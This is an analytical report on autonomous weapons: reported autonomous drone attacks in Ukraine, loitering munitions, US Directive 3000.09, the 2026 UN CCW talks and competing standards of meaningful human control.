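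To avoid jamming without relying on autonomy, both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the video and the pilot's commands, and radio jammers have no effect on it. But it adds weight, limits range and sometimes breaks, so these drones are better suited to attacks near the front than to strikes on distant cities.

### The test near Bakhmut

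At a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London in June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) treats his interview as the most compelling evidence so far that software alone has decided to kill people.

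By his account, the test involved ten quadcopters and took place near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. People chose the area and programmed the route. The Ukrainian site dev.ua reports that the drones were to fly 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets. From then on the software chose what to attack. "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video," Kokhanovskyy said. Niles adds in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that piloted drones later went to the area and found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

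There is little evidence for this. The only named source is a man who makes drones for a living, and reports disagree about his part in the test. Niles describes the drones as his company's aircraft. *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* ("Ukraine tested fully autonomous killer combat drones two years ago"), on the Hungarian site PCWPlus, reports that his current company took no part, though he claimed first-hand knowledge. Ukrainian military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions about the test. Ukraine bans its drones from choosing human targets by themselves in the final stage of an attack, so officials would have good reason to keep quiet whether or not the test happened.

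Nobody watched the attack either. The piloted drones found bodies in a heavily contested area, where artillery or other drones could also have caused the deaths, so even an honest witness would have had to infer what happened. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that such weapons may leave no operator logs or video. The lack of a link to an operator made the test notable, and it is also one reason the test is so hard to confirm.

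The test is still plausible, since quadcopters and software for recognising vehicles were widely available by 2024. It is much less clear how well the drones worked. If one drone hit each target, the two soldiers and the truck account for three of the ten drones. The other seven may have crashed, missed, found nothing or hit the same truck, and Kokhanovskyy's published remarks do not show which of these happened.

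They also leave unclear what the software could distinguish. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, which suggests that the software picked out people and vehicles from the background and did little else. If so, only the choice of area separated enemy soldiers from anyone else. A soldier trying to surrender would have been a target, and so would a civilian who had stayed behind.

Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test, according to Niles. An academic mentioned by Tom's Hardware concluded that the test must have shown that drones are more effective with people in the loop. That is possible, but Ukraine's ban could also explain why there was no second test, as could the lack of video, which would have left the developers with little to learn from.

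### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Like Meduza's article, it relies on The New York Times, whose reporters spoke to Ukrainian officials and to experts who had examined the wreckage.

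These experts believe that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Near the end of the flight, software trained to recognise propane tanks was to choose the exact target. But the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there before reaching the tanks.

The three people seem to have died because of a failure in the inner control loops, which keep a vehicle flying and on course. Even perfect recognition of propane tanks would not have saved them. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building, but would then have hit the tanks, which could have killed more people. None of the published accounts describes a software check for people near the tanks.

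There is good evidence that nobody was steering the drones. Meduza reports that they had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. But a drone that flies to stored coordinates also needs no antenna, so this does not show that the software was choosing targets.

The better evidence comes from a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian experts who examined one said it was unencrypted. They found terrain images that the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object it was supposed to recognise and attack. If they read the code correctly, the developers intended the drone to choose its own target. Nvidia confirmed from the reporters' photographs that the hardware was its own, but that does not establish what the software did.

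Finding such a computer in a weapon is little proof that the weapon can recognise targets. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The module might recognise targets, but it could also be matching the ground below with stored images to navigate, as Tomahawks have done for decades.

Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones of this type, each with an Nvidia module, but as Meduza notes, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The claim that it had the same equipment therefore depends on Ukrainian investigators, whose country is at war with Russia. They are probably right, since the drone was flying with the others and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before that day. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a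 Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Earlier cases may have gone undocumented, because investigators cannot examine a drone's computer if it has burned up.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that the operators chose "a target category, not a victim", but on the Ukrainian account they also chose a petrol station in a city, where they could expect to find drivers and staff. They knew much more about where the drone would explode than whoever launched the quadcopters near Bakhmut, who chose an area for the software to search. Reports describe both attacks as fully autonomous, but the software in Zaporizhzhia was only meant to select an object within one small site, rather like the American skeets that select a vehicle from a group below them.

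He argues more convincingly that once jamming has cut a drone's link, only what people entered before launch can still count as human control, and nobody can check afterwards what the drone saw. Both countries are continuing such experiments. Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea. By late August nobody had reported any deaths from the Ukrainian tests.

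### Range, endurance and predictability

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired by 2023. They concluded that as weapons with sensor-based targeting fly further and stay up longer, it becomes harder to predict where, when and against whom they will use force. The models for attacking people could fly for between 15 minutes and six hours, and had ranges of 5 to 50 km. A weapon with a range of 5 km can reach about 79 square kilometres around its launcher, while one with a range of 50 km can reach nearly 7,900 square kilometres.

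Civilians may well be present in those areas. Of the 24 munitions, 14 had target profiles for people, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas.

A munition may search a much smaller area than it can reach. A commander can send one with a range of 50 km to a single field. The drones near Bakhmut flew at most 5 km before they began searching, yet their users apparently knew less about what the drones would hit than the Russians who sent drones to a petrol station in a city behind the front line. Longer range makes an attack less predictable mainly when the user uses it to search a larger area. Longer endurance makes an attack less predictable more directly, because people and vehicles keep moving while the munition is in the air.

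Armed forces reply that autonomy offers speed, scale and survivability, according to Small Wars Journal. For example, a weapon that needs no approval can attack before a launcher drives off, and it keeps working when the enemy jams its link to the operator. This is a good case for autonomy's military value, but it does not address the complaint about predictability.

The other reply answers it, at least in part. A munition that can circle for longer gives its operator more time to decide. Bode and Watts themselves report that manufacturers present most current loitering munitions as needing an operator's approval to strike, and many as letting the operator call off an attack. Crews can recover some models that have not exploded. An extra hour in the air could make an attack with such a weapon more predictable, because the operator can watch a house until the family has left.

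Both sides have a point, but about different situations. Longer endurance helps while the link works and someone is watching, but makes the outcome less certain when the weapon is searching alone. A jammer can cut the link mid-flight, and what happens next depends on how the designers programmed the munition. It may crash harmlessly, continue towards a target the operator has already marked, or start looking for one itself.

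Bode and Watts inferred their finding from what the weapons are designed to do. They had to rely largely on manufacturers' descriptions, which they acknowledge reveal little, and they did not measure how often munitions hit something their users had not expected. They also think automation bias may sometimes make an operator's approval less meaningful.

The requirement for an operator's approval may not be permanent either. Bode and Watts quote the head of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade munitions, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". Small Wars Journal warns that after a military buys a weapon, a software update can greatly expand what it does. A government could therefore buy loitering munitions that require an operator's approval and remove that requirement a few months into a war.

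## How US policy and the United Nations talks treat these weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, normally requires three senior Pentagon officials to agree before American forces can change a loitering munition so that it no longer waits for an operator's approval. No treaty contains a similar requirement. In September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, but states have not yet decided whether to make it part of binding law.

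### The American definitions

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets:

- An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but the operator can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose the moment to fire and steer the weapon in.

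Management by consent therefore makes a weapon semi-autonomous, while management by exception makes it autonomous but operator-supervised.

A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A commander who sends a bomb with 40 skeets against a column of tanks has selected a group, even though the sensors determine which vehicles are hit. A munition sent to look for tanks in a valley is autonomous, because the commander has selected only a type of target.

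Missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify. They count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics to "maximize the probability" that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. But even the best tactics can leave that probability low. The old anti-ship Tomahawk, for example, could easily have found a tanker before it found the right warship. A similar missile today could arguably count as semi-autonomous because its crew would have intended to hit one particular ship.

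The directive defines an operator as a person. Sari (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, points out that only a person can therefore make the choice reserved to the operator. If a computer picked a building and sent its coordinates to a missile with nobody involved, no operator would have selected the missile's target.

The US directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a separate judgment about each target, so a commander could presumably comply by studying the search area before launching a munition that then selects its own targets. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator.

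The current version of the directive took effect in January 2023, but the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" dates from the original 2012 version. It is unclear whether the department has revised the directive in 2026.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive's flow chart comes down to three questions:

1. Can the weapon select and attack targets by itself in any of its modes? If not, it needs no senior review.
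2. If it can, does it belong to one of the exempt groups? The main ones are operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, vehicles or ships by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers, are also exempt.
3. If it is not exempt, have senior officials already approved a version that is not substantially different? If not, it needs a review.

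The land-attack Tomahawk is not an autonomous weapon under the directive because people select its targets. Planners choose the building, and the missile flies to its coordinates. If a controller sends a new aimpoint over the satellite link, a person is still selecting the target. The missile flies and navigates without human help, but the directive's definition of autonomy does not depend on that.

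LOCAAS could have fallen into any of the three categories. The original version attacked the first object that matched, so it was autonomous, and because it was an offensive weapon, none of the exemptions for defence would have applied. The version tested in 2005 reported targets and waited for approval, which would make it semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. If the designers had let it attack unless the operator vetoed the attack in time, it would have been operator-supervised and would have needed senior review, like the original version.

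Like the original LOCAAS, a Harpy that attacks a radar without approval is autonomous, because the user has chosen only types of radar. The directive does not bind Israel, but if the US military bought the Harpy ready-made, the officials would apparently have to approve it only before fielding, because there would be no American development to review. The Harop, whose operator picks the target on video, is semi-autonomous as long as it has no mode in which it attacks on its own. A weapon with both modes needs the review even if its crews always intend to use the manual one.

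The exemptions are more debatable. The Patriot's automatic mode seems to be exempt, since an operator can veto its shots at incoming missiles. The exemption is reasonable because a base under missile attack has little time to seek approval. But in the two shootdowns of 2003, the Patriot system misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles, so its defensive purpose did not make its choice of targets safe.

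### What the reviewers look for

The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, review the weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to "non-targets", and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before fielding, they also need evidence from realistic tests and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

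The directive sets no maximum error rate. Its aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the reviewers decide what is acceptable. In the earlier example, a search munition had a 39 percent chance of attacking something harmless if no target was present. The reviewers could reject it, approve it only for empty desert, or ask for better software. They would first need to know how often it would fly over areas with no target, which depends on how commanders would use it.

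The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole review in cases of "urgent military need". A waiver may be sensible in a major war, but commanders would then also have the least time to test a weapon and the most reason to want one that resists jamming.

The directive would not have required senior review for the weapons that hit the Chinese embassy or, if it was a Tomahawk, the school in Minab, because people had selected the targets. A policy on autonomy can reasonably leave bad target files to other rules, but classifying a weapon as "semi-autonomous" doesn't guarantee that people chose its target carefully.

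### The argument over definitions in 2026

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that the department's push to put AI into weapons has shown that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. He thinks the existing definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. The examples above give him some support, since the Tomahawk and the Harpy are easy to classify under the directive, and the hard cases are mostly about what counts as an operator's selection.

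The phrase "fully autonomous weapons" caused more confusion. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used it in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its AI. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that he has "no problem" with what the company said. He objects to the phrase, which he thinks does everybody a disservice "because nobody knows what they mean".

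A company that wants to restrict how customers use its product needs a clearer term than "fully autonomous." The term would surely cover the original LOCAAS and the self-directed Harpy. It might not cover a munition that attacks unless somebody vetoes it, although that munition would count as autonomous under the directive. It probably doesn't cover AI that recommends buildings as targets to a Tomahawk planner, even though a planner who trusts the AI too much could approve an attack on a school.

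Horowitz also describes Ukrainian weapons that can continue on their own if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre, perhaps using a library of targets they are allowed to hit. He calls this ability an "absolute necessity" for armed forces that face heavy jamming. Under the directive, such a drone would be semi-autonomous if the pilot had already marked a tank and the software only followed it. If the software picked a tank from its library after the link failed, the drone would have an autonomous mode and need senior review, even if a pilot flew it for 95 percent of the way.

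### The UN experts' description

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, which restricts particular types of weapon through separate protocols. Its expert group met for 30 days over three years and adopted a report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, quotes it. The description has four parts:

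- The system combines one or more weapons with technological components "operating together".
- It is capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target".
- It can do this in a way that kills people.
- It can do this "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The word "capable" widens the description. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained shortly before the adoption that neither what a system was designed to do nor its primary function matters. The Harpy's makers designed it to destroy radars, but it can kill the crew inside one, so it fits the description.

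Under the December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS, a weapon could already count as a LAWS even if a person had set the parameters of its targets. The chair's explanation of the final text is more precise and very close to the American directive. The chair explains that a system is still covered if a person chooses a category of targets and the system picks the objects within it. A "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation of tanks, is different because the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified it themselves.

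| Weapon | Under the US directive | Senior review | Under the UN description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-attack Tomahawk | Semi-autonomous | No | Not covered |
| LOCAAS without an operator | Autonomous | Yes | Covered |
| LOCAAS that waits for approval | Semi-autonomous | No | Not covered, unless it can also attack without approval |
| Search munition that attacks unless vetoed | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes | Probably covered |
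| Harpy attacking by itself | Autonomous | Yes, if the US acquires it | Covered |

One difficulty is that the same weapon, with the same capability, can be used against a specific group in one attack and not in the next. A commander could send the original LOCAAS against a tank column that scouts had just reported, and the next day send the same model to search a valley. It could choose its own targets on both days. The chair's explanation suggests that the description might not cover the first attack, but his emphasis on capability suggests that it always covers the weapon. States could avoid the problem by applying the description to the weapon and any restrictions to each use.

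Sari also doubts the chair's statement that the new phrase "operating together" means the same as "functionally integrated", the phrase used in earlier drafts. Those drafts covered only components that were functionally integrated with the weapon, which excluded things like a weather station that sends a missile battery useful data the battery can do without. In a network, one sensor may spot a target and a computer may confirm it before another machine attacks, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. States might then have to carry out legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon.

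This matters for the Tomahawk, which is outside the description only because people choose its targets. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher, software identifies it, and a second program sends its coordinates to a missile already in flight. The missile would work as it does now, but the satellite, software and missile together would identify, select and attack a target without a person. The wider phrase seems to fit that arrangement better than the old one, although lawyers will have trouble deciding which parts of the network to review.

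### Control and human judgment in the UN text

The chair presented the report to states the following week and said that it requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The report also contains measures to reduce risk, which depend on people being able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

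The word order matters to some campaigners. On the day of the adoption, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control", as the December draft had done by putting it before both words. The chair's wording puts "human" after "control", so a government could argue that technical limits in the software provide the control while a person supplies the judgment at launch. The change may not matter much in practice, because Russia and Austria both speak of human control anyway.

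Human Rights Watch also wanted to keep two points from the draft. The first was an assurance that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters. A Harpy could comply, since it works from a list of radars that people loaded before launch. The second was the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, which is much harder for the Harpy and the original LOCAAS to provide. A timer that disarms the munition after half an hour would deactivate it in a sense, but nobody could use it to stop the weapon early on learning that a bus had entered the search area.

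The requirement to understand a weapon's effects does not by itself limit the risk a commander may accept. A commander could understand that a munition has a 39 percent chance of attacking the wrong object and still use it, unless another rule makes that risk unacceptable.

Before the report's adoption, Turkey's delegate said that its references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey also reads each "must" in the text as restating a state's existing obligations. If most states read the report this way, it would change little for a country that believes its weapons are already lawful.

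Supporters of a treaty were disappointed too. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still called the final text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### What the Review Conference decided

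At the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, member states gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST reports that they postponed deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday, the proposed protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term that apparently nobody could explain. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold criticises the result, and much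 of this happened in private, but the final wording fits his account.

The main positions were as follows:

- The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty.
- Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. In September it had said that human control matters but that each state should decide what form it takes.
- China had supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention, and wanted a mandate that everybody could accept.
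- Britain had also wanted a new mandate with broad support, and stressed that the work should draw on legal, military and technical experts.
- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

Support for a treaty seems to be growing, but the usual figures measure different things. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in November 2026, but that figure includes some that were merely open to negotiating a binding instrument.

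The convention works by consensus, so even 98 of its 128 members cannot outvote the others. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", and the group's previous mandate did ask it only to formulate elements of an instrument. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. They could probably finish one faster there, but a treaty without the United States and Russia would leave out two of the countries most likely to build and use such weapons.

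### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one". The same applies if the target turns out to have special protection, as a hospital does, or if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duty customary law, which binds them too. The ICRC's version requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack.

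The article does not mention a data link. It probably does not require one, since nobody can call back an artillery shell and states do not consider shells unlawful for that reason. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack.

On that reading, somebody must both know about the problem and be able to act on it. If the headquarters directing a Block IV Tomahawk learns that the target building is full of refugees, it has to divert the missile while it still can, unless a jammer has cut the link and made that practically impossible. In the Navy's retargeting test, the team on the ground would have been the first to see a problem, but only the fleet headquarters had the authority to redirect the missile. In Belgrade, commanders could have recalled the bomber, but no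 problem had become apparent to them because one intelligence officer's doubts never reached them.

Under the British reading, a military that buys weapons it cannot recall will rarely have a duty to recall them. Another part of Article 57 partly closes this gap by requiring attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons and methods. If a commander has two suitable munitions and only one can be recalled, this rule may oblige the commander to use that one, but not if its communications link is likely to fail or if it is needed for a more dangerous target.

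The longer a weapon flies, the more this choice matters. Suppose that in a certain area, something happens on average once every 20 hours that would make an attack unlawful, such as the arrival of a convoy of refugees. If such events are random, the chance of at least one during a flight of t hours is:

P(change) = 1 − exp(−t ÷ 20)

The chance is less than 0.1 percent for a bomb that falls for 50 seconds, about 2.5 percent for a half-hour LOCAAS flight, 9 percent for a 110-minute Tomahawk flight and 36 percent for a Harpy that circles for nine hours. These figures use an invented rate, and a munition may strike long before its fuel runs out. Still, the comparison with artillery shells is a much better argument for the skeets than for the Harpy.

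When a search munition has no link, it is unclear to whom the problem should "become apparent". Its software may detect a red cross on a roof if engineers have trained it to, but it cannot detect that the soldiers in a lorry have surrendered. The commander might learn this by radio but be unable to pass it on to the munition. Lawyers who accept such weapons can answer that the commander must take this possibility into account before launch by choosing a small area and a short search. That seems right as a minimum, and it would make a nine-hour search over inhabited country very hard to justify.

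American policy goes a little further for weapons that use AI. One of the Pentagon's ethical principles, which Directive 3000.09 incorporates, calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". An automatic cut-off might satisfy this principle, but it would not help when the weapon works as designed and the situation on the ground has changed.

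### The Red Cross proposal and the case against it

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants new rules because it does not think the existing ones are clear enough. In a working paper for the UN talks, it calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly (ICRC, 2026). It would let other autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks or air defence radars.

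The second rule excludes things that become military targets through their use or location. A block of flats with a command post in the basement may be a lawful target, but a sensor cannot tell it from the block next door. The Harpy and LOCAAS would comply with this rule, since they look for military radars, tanks and launchers. The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia would break it, because propane tanks are ordinary civilian equipment. The quadcopters that reportedly attacked soldiers near Bakhmut would fall under the ban on targeting people.

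Since 2021 the Red Cross has also proposed limiting how long, over how wide an area and in what situations people may use these weapons, and requiring that people supervise them and be able to intervene in time. The limit on area would reduce false attacks, as in the earlier LOCAAS example. The intervention requirement would go beyond Article 57 as Britain reads it. To meet it, a Harpy would probably need a working link, or would have to search so briefly that there would be nothing to intervene in.

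The United States objected in 2025 to treating human judgment and control as one standard. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it argued that this was a new term with no basis in the laws of war and that states understand it differently. It wanted the group to spell out the existing rules in detail, with specific measures to help forces follow them. Turkey's statement shows that states do disagree about the term's meaning, but "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase on which the United States has built its own policy, is just as open to interpretation.

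The objection is also much weaker against the Red Cross's more specific limits. A maximum search area or time does not depend on how anyone defines control, and Directive 3000.09 already calls for weapons to stay within an area and a time that suit the commander. The remaining dispute is over who sets those limits and whether they bind every state. A single figure for all weapons would be a mistake, since 50 square kilometres of open sea may be safer to search than one square kilometre of a town. The limits could instead depend on how many civilians are nearby, but soldiers would then need reliable information about who is in the area.

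Russia's delegate told the September meeting that autonomous weapons have "big advantages" and can reduce the harm done in war. A munition that recognises a launcher and hits it precisely could indeed spare people who would have died in an artillery barrage. But the benefit depends on what the weapon replaces and how often it picks the wrong object, and governments that make this argument have published very little about either.

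## Competing standards of meaningful human control, applied to these weapons

Most governments at the UN talks accept that people should keep some control over weapons, though they use different terms for it. They disagree about when a person must exercise that control and how much the person must know. Two cases show how the main proposals differ. In the first, planners send a Tomahawk to the coordinates of a building. In the second, a commander sends a search munition like the original LOCAAS to look for missile launchers in a valley, and nobody approves the attack before it happens.

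### A judgment about each attack

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) lists the three requirements that Article 36 set when it introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The people who plan an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting each target and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

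In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Roff, a political scientist, and Moyes, who helped to run Article 36, developed this into a fuller account. They start from the premises that a machine using force with no human control at all is unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding why, is not really in control. They want predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, someone who can be held accountable, and the potential for timely intervention.

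They apply these requirements to each "attack" in the legal sense, and they want the judgment made at the tactical level, close to the fighting. A general therefore cannot claim to control every strike in a campaign just by ordering the campaign.

A Tomahawk sent to a building fits this standard well if the target file is accurate. The official who approves the strike may rank far above the tactical level but is judging one particular attack, which seems to be what matters. On the evidence so far, the school strike in Minab would fail the standard even if the missile worked perfectly, because the planners lacked accurate information about the building. This result is an advantage of the standard over Directive 3000.09, which requires no senior review of such a weapon.

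The search munition is harder to judge. Roff and Moyes would require a new human order before a weapon moves from one attack to the next, but a one-way munition strikes only once, so this rule never constrains it. Control therefore depends on how large an area and how long a search can count as one attack, which they acknowledge the law leaves partly open. A commander who has studied a small valley and launches a ten-minute search there has plausibly judged the attack, but one who sends a Harpy over a whole province for nine hours has not. Roff and Moyes warn that if armed forces define "attack" too broadly, the human judgment that the law already requires will mean very little. This seems to be their best argument, although they give no numerical limit for the area or duration of an attack.

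They require timely intervention, but "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system or process can intervene instead of a person. A timer that disarms the munition might therefore qualify.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, proposed a much stricter standard in 2014. A commander would need "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly. A Tomahawk controller with a working link can divert the missile but cannot see who is in the building, so even this strike would not meet the standard without a live view from another source. The search munition has no link, so it would not meet the standard either, and nor would an ordinary artillery shell.

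### Starting from weapons already in use

Horowitz and Scharre consider that stricter standard unrealistic, because for most of history soldiers have had neither a full view of the target nor a way to recall a projectile. Horowitz and Scharre looked instead at weapons that armed forces already use without much controversy, and found three things in common:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
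- They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and operators have trained with it, so that people can control its use effectively.

They contrast this with a person who sits in a room and presses a button each time a bulb lights up. If each press fires a weapon, a person has fired it, but without meaningful control. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too distant to see also depends entirely on sensors and may have only seconds, but uses knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. Different people can also hold different parts of the information, as when one person chooses a target and another releases the bomb.

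A Tomahawk meets this standard with or without a satellite link. Whether the Minab strike met it depends on how one reads the words "given what they know". An official whose file described a naval building had enough information on one reading, but the wrong information on another. Horowitz and Scharre add that relying on other people's work does not mean "blind trust". If commanders did bypass alerts about outdated intelligence, as CNN's sources claim, the strike would probably fail the standard.

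The search munition could also pass, but only if the commander knew what else was in the valley and how often the weapon makes mistakes there. In the earlier example, an informed decision would require knowing that the chance of a false attack was 39 percent, not just that the software rejected 95 percent of look-alikes.

The drawback of this approach is that it takes current practice as the benchmark. Horowitz and Scharre argue, probably correctly, that states will not adopt a definition that rules out weapons they already use without controversy. But this does not show that people control those weapons well.

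### Control in name only

One of their examples is the automatic air defence system, which at least 30 countries had by 2015. People set its rules of engagement, switch it on, monitor it and can switch it off. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, examined 28 such systems and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They think each new automatic function took away some of the operator's work, until in some situations the remaining control was almost meaningless. Armed forces gradually came to treat this smaller role as normal.

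Bode and Watts's cases include the two Patriot shootdowns and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian air defence crew shot down on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. The crew had been told that cruise missiles were coming, could not reach their superiors, and had about ten seconds to interpret what they saw. Bode and Watts think the crew was probably operating the system manually, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to have confused them. If so, a person made the decision to fire but had very little chance of making it well.

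Bode and Watts conclude that operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choice. They should also be able to abort the attack. Studies of other automated systems reach similar conclusions. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on people working with robot swarms, concludes that control depends on what operators can see, contest and override, and that having a human in the loop is not enough. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds that people who supervise a reliable system for a long time lose concentration, and may still appear to be supervising when they have stopped making independent judgments.

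A Tomahawk controller meets these conditions for control of the missile but barely meets them for the choice of target. If a navy added a controller only to satisfy a rule, that person would have only nominal control over the choice of target unless also given a current view of the target building.

The search munition fails this standard outright, because nobody questions its choice of target. Adding an operator might not help much. If the operator sees a rough image labelled "launcher" and stops only one false declaration in ten, the chance of a false attack in the earlier example falls from 39 to 36 percent.

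Bode and Watts chose well-known failures, so their cases do not show how often human control is only nominal. An air force could test its own operators by inserting false targets into exercises and counting how many they reject. The results would be much better evidence of how an approval rule works in practice than the wording of the rule.

### Different control for different weapons

Some scholars think the control required should vary with the weapon and the setting instead of following a single standard. They start from three purposes of human control: a person should be able to prevent a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians, somebody should be answerable under criminal law, and a person should make the decision to kill. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works, including whether it loiters or uses software that has learned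 from data.

In one version of this approach, a person chooses each target by default, perhaps from a list drawn up by software. States could agree on exceptions. A system that only shoots down incoming missiles might be allowed to fire unless its supervisor vetoed the shot. In a desert or on the high seas, with no civilians present, software might be allowed to pick a target and wait for a person to approve it. Weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves would be prohibited unless the area and time were so tightly restricted that the commander was effectively making the choice.

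The Tomahawk meets the default because planners chose the building. The original LOCAAS would fail in an ordinary valley. The later version would pass because it reported several possible targets for a person to choose from, but a version that proposed only one for approval would need an exception. These results seem sensible, and they resemble a choice that Britain's Royal Air Force made. Its Brimstone missile originally searched for vehicles within a set area, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the air force asked for a modification that would let a person pick out the target with a laser.

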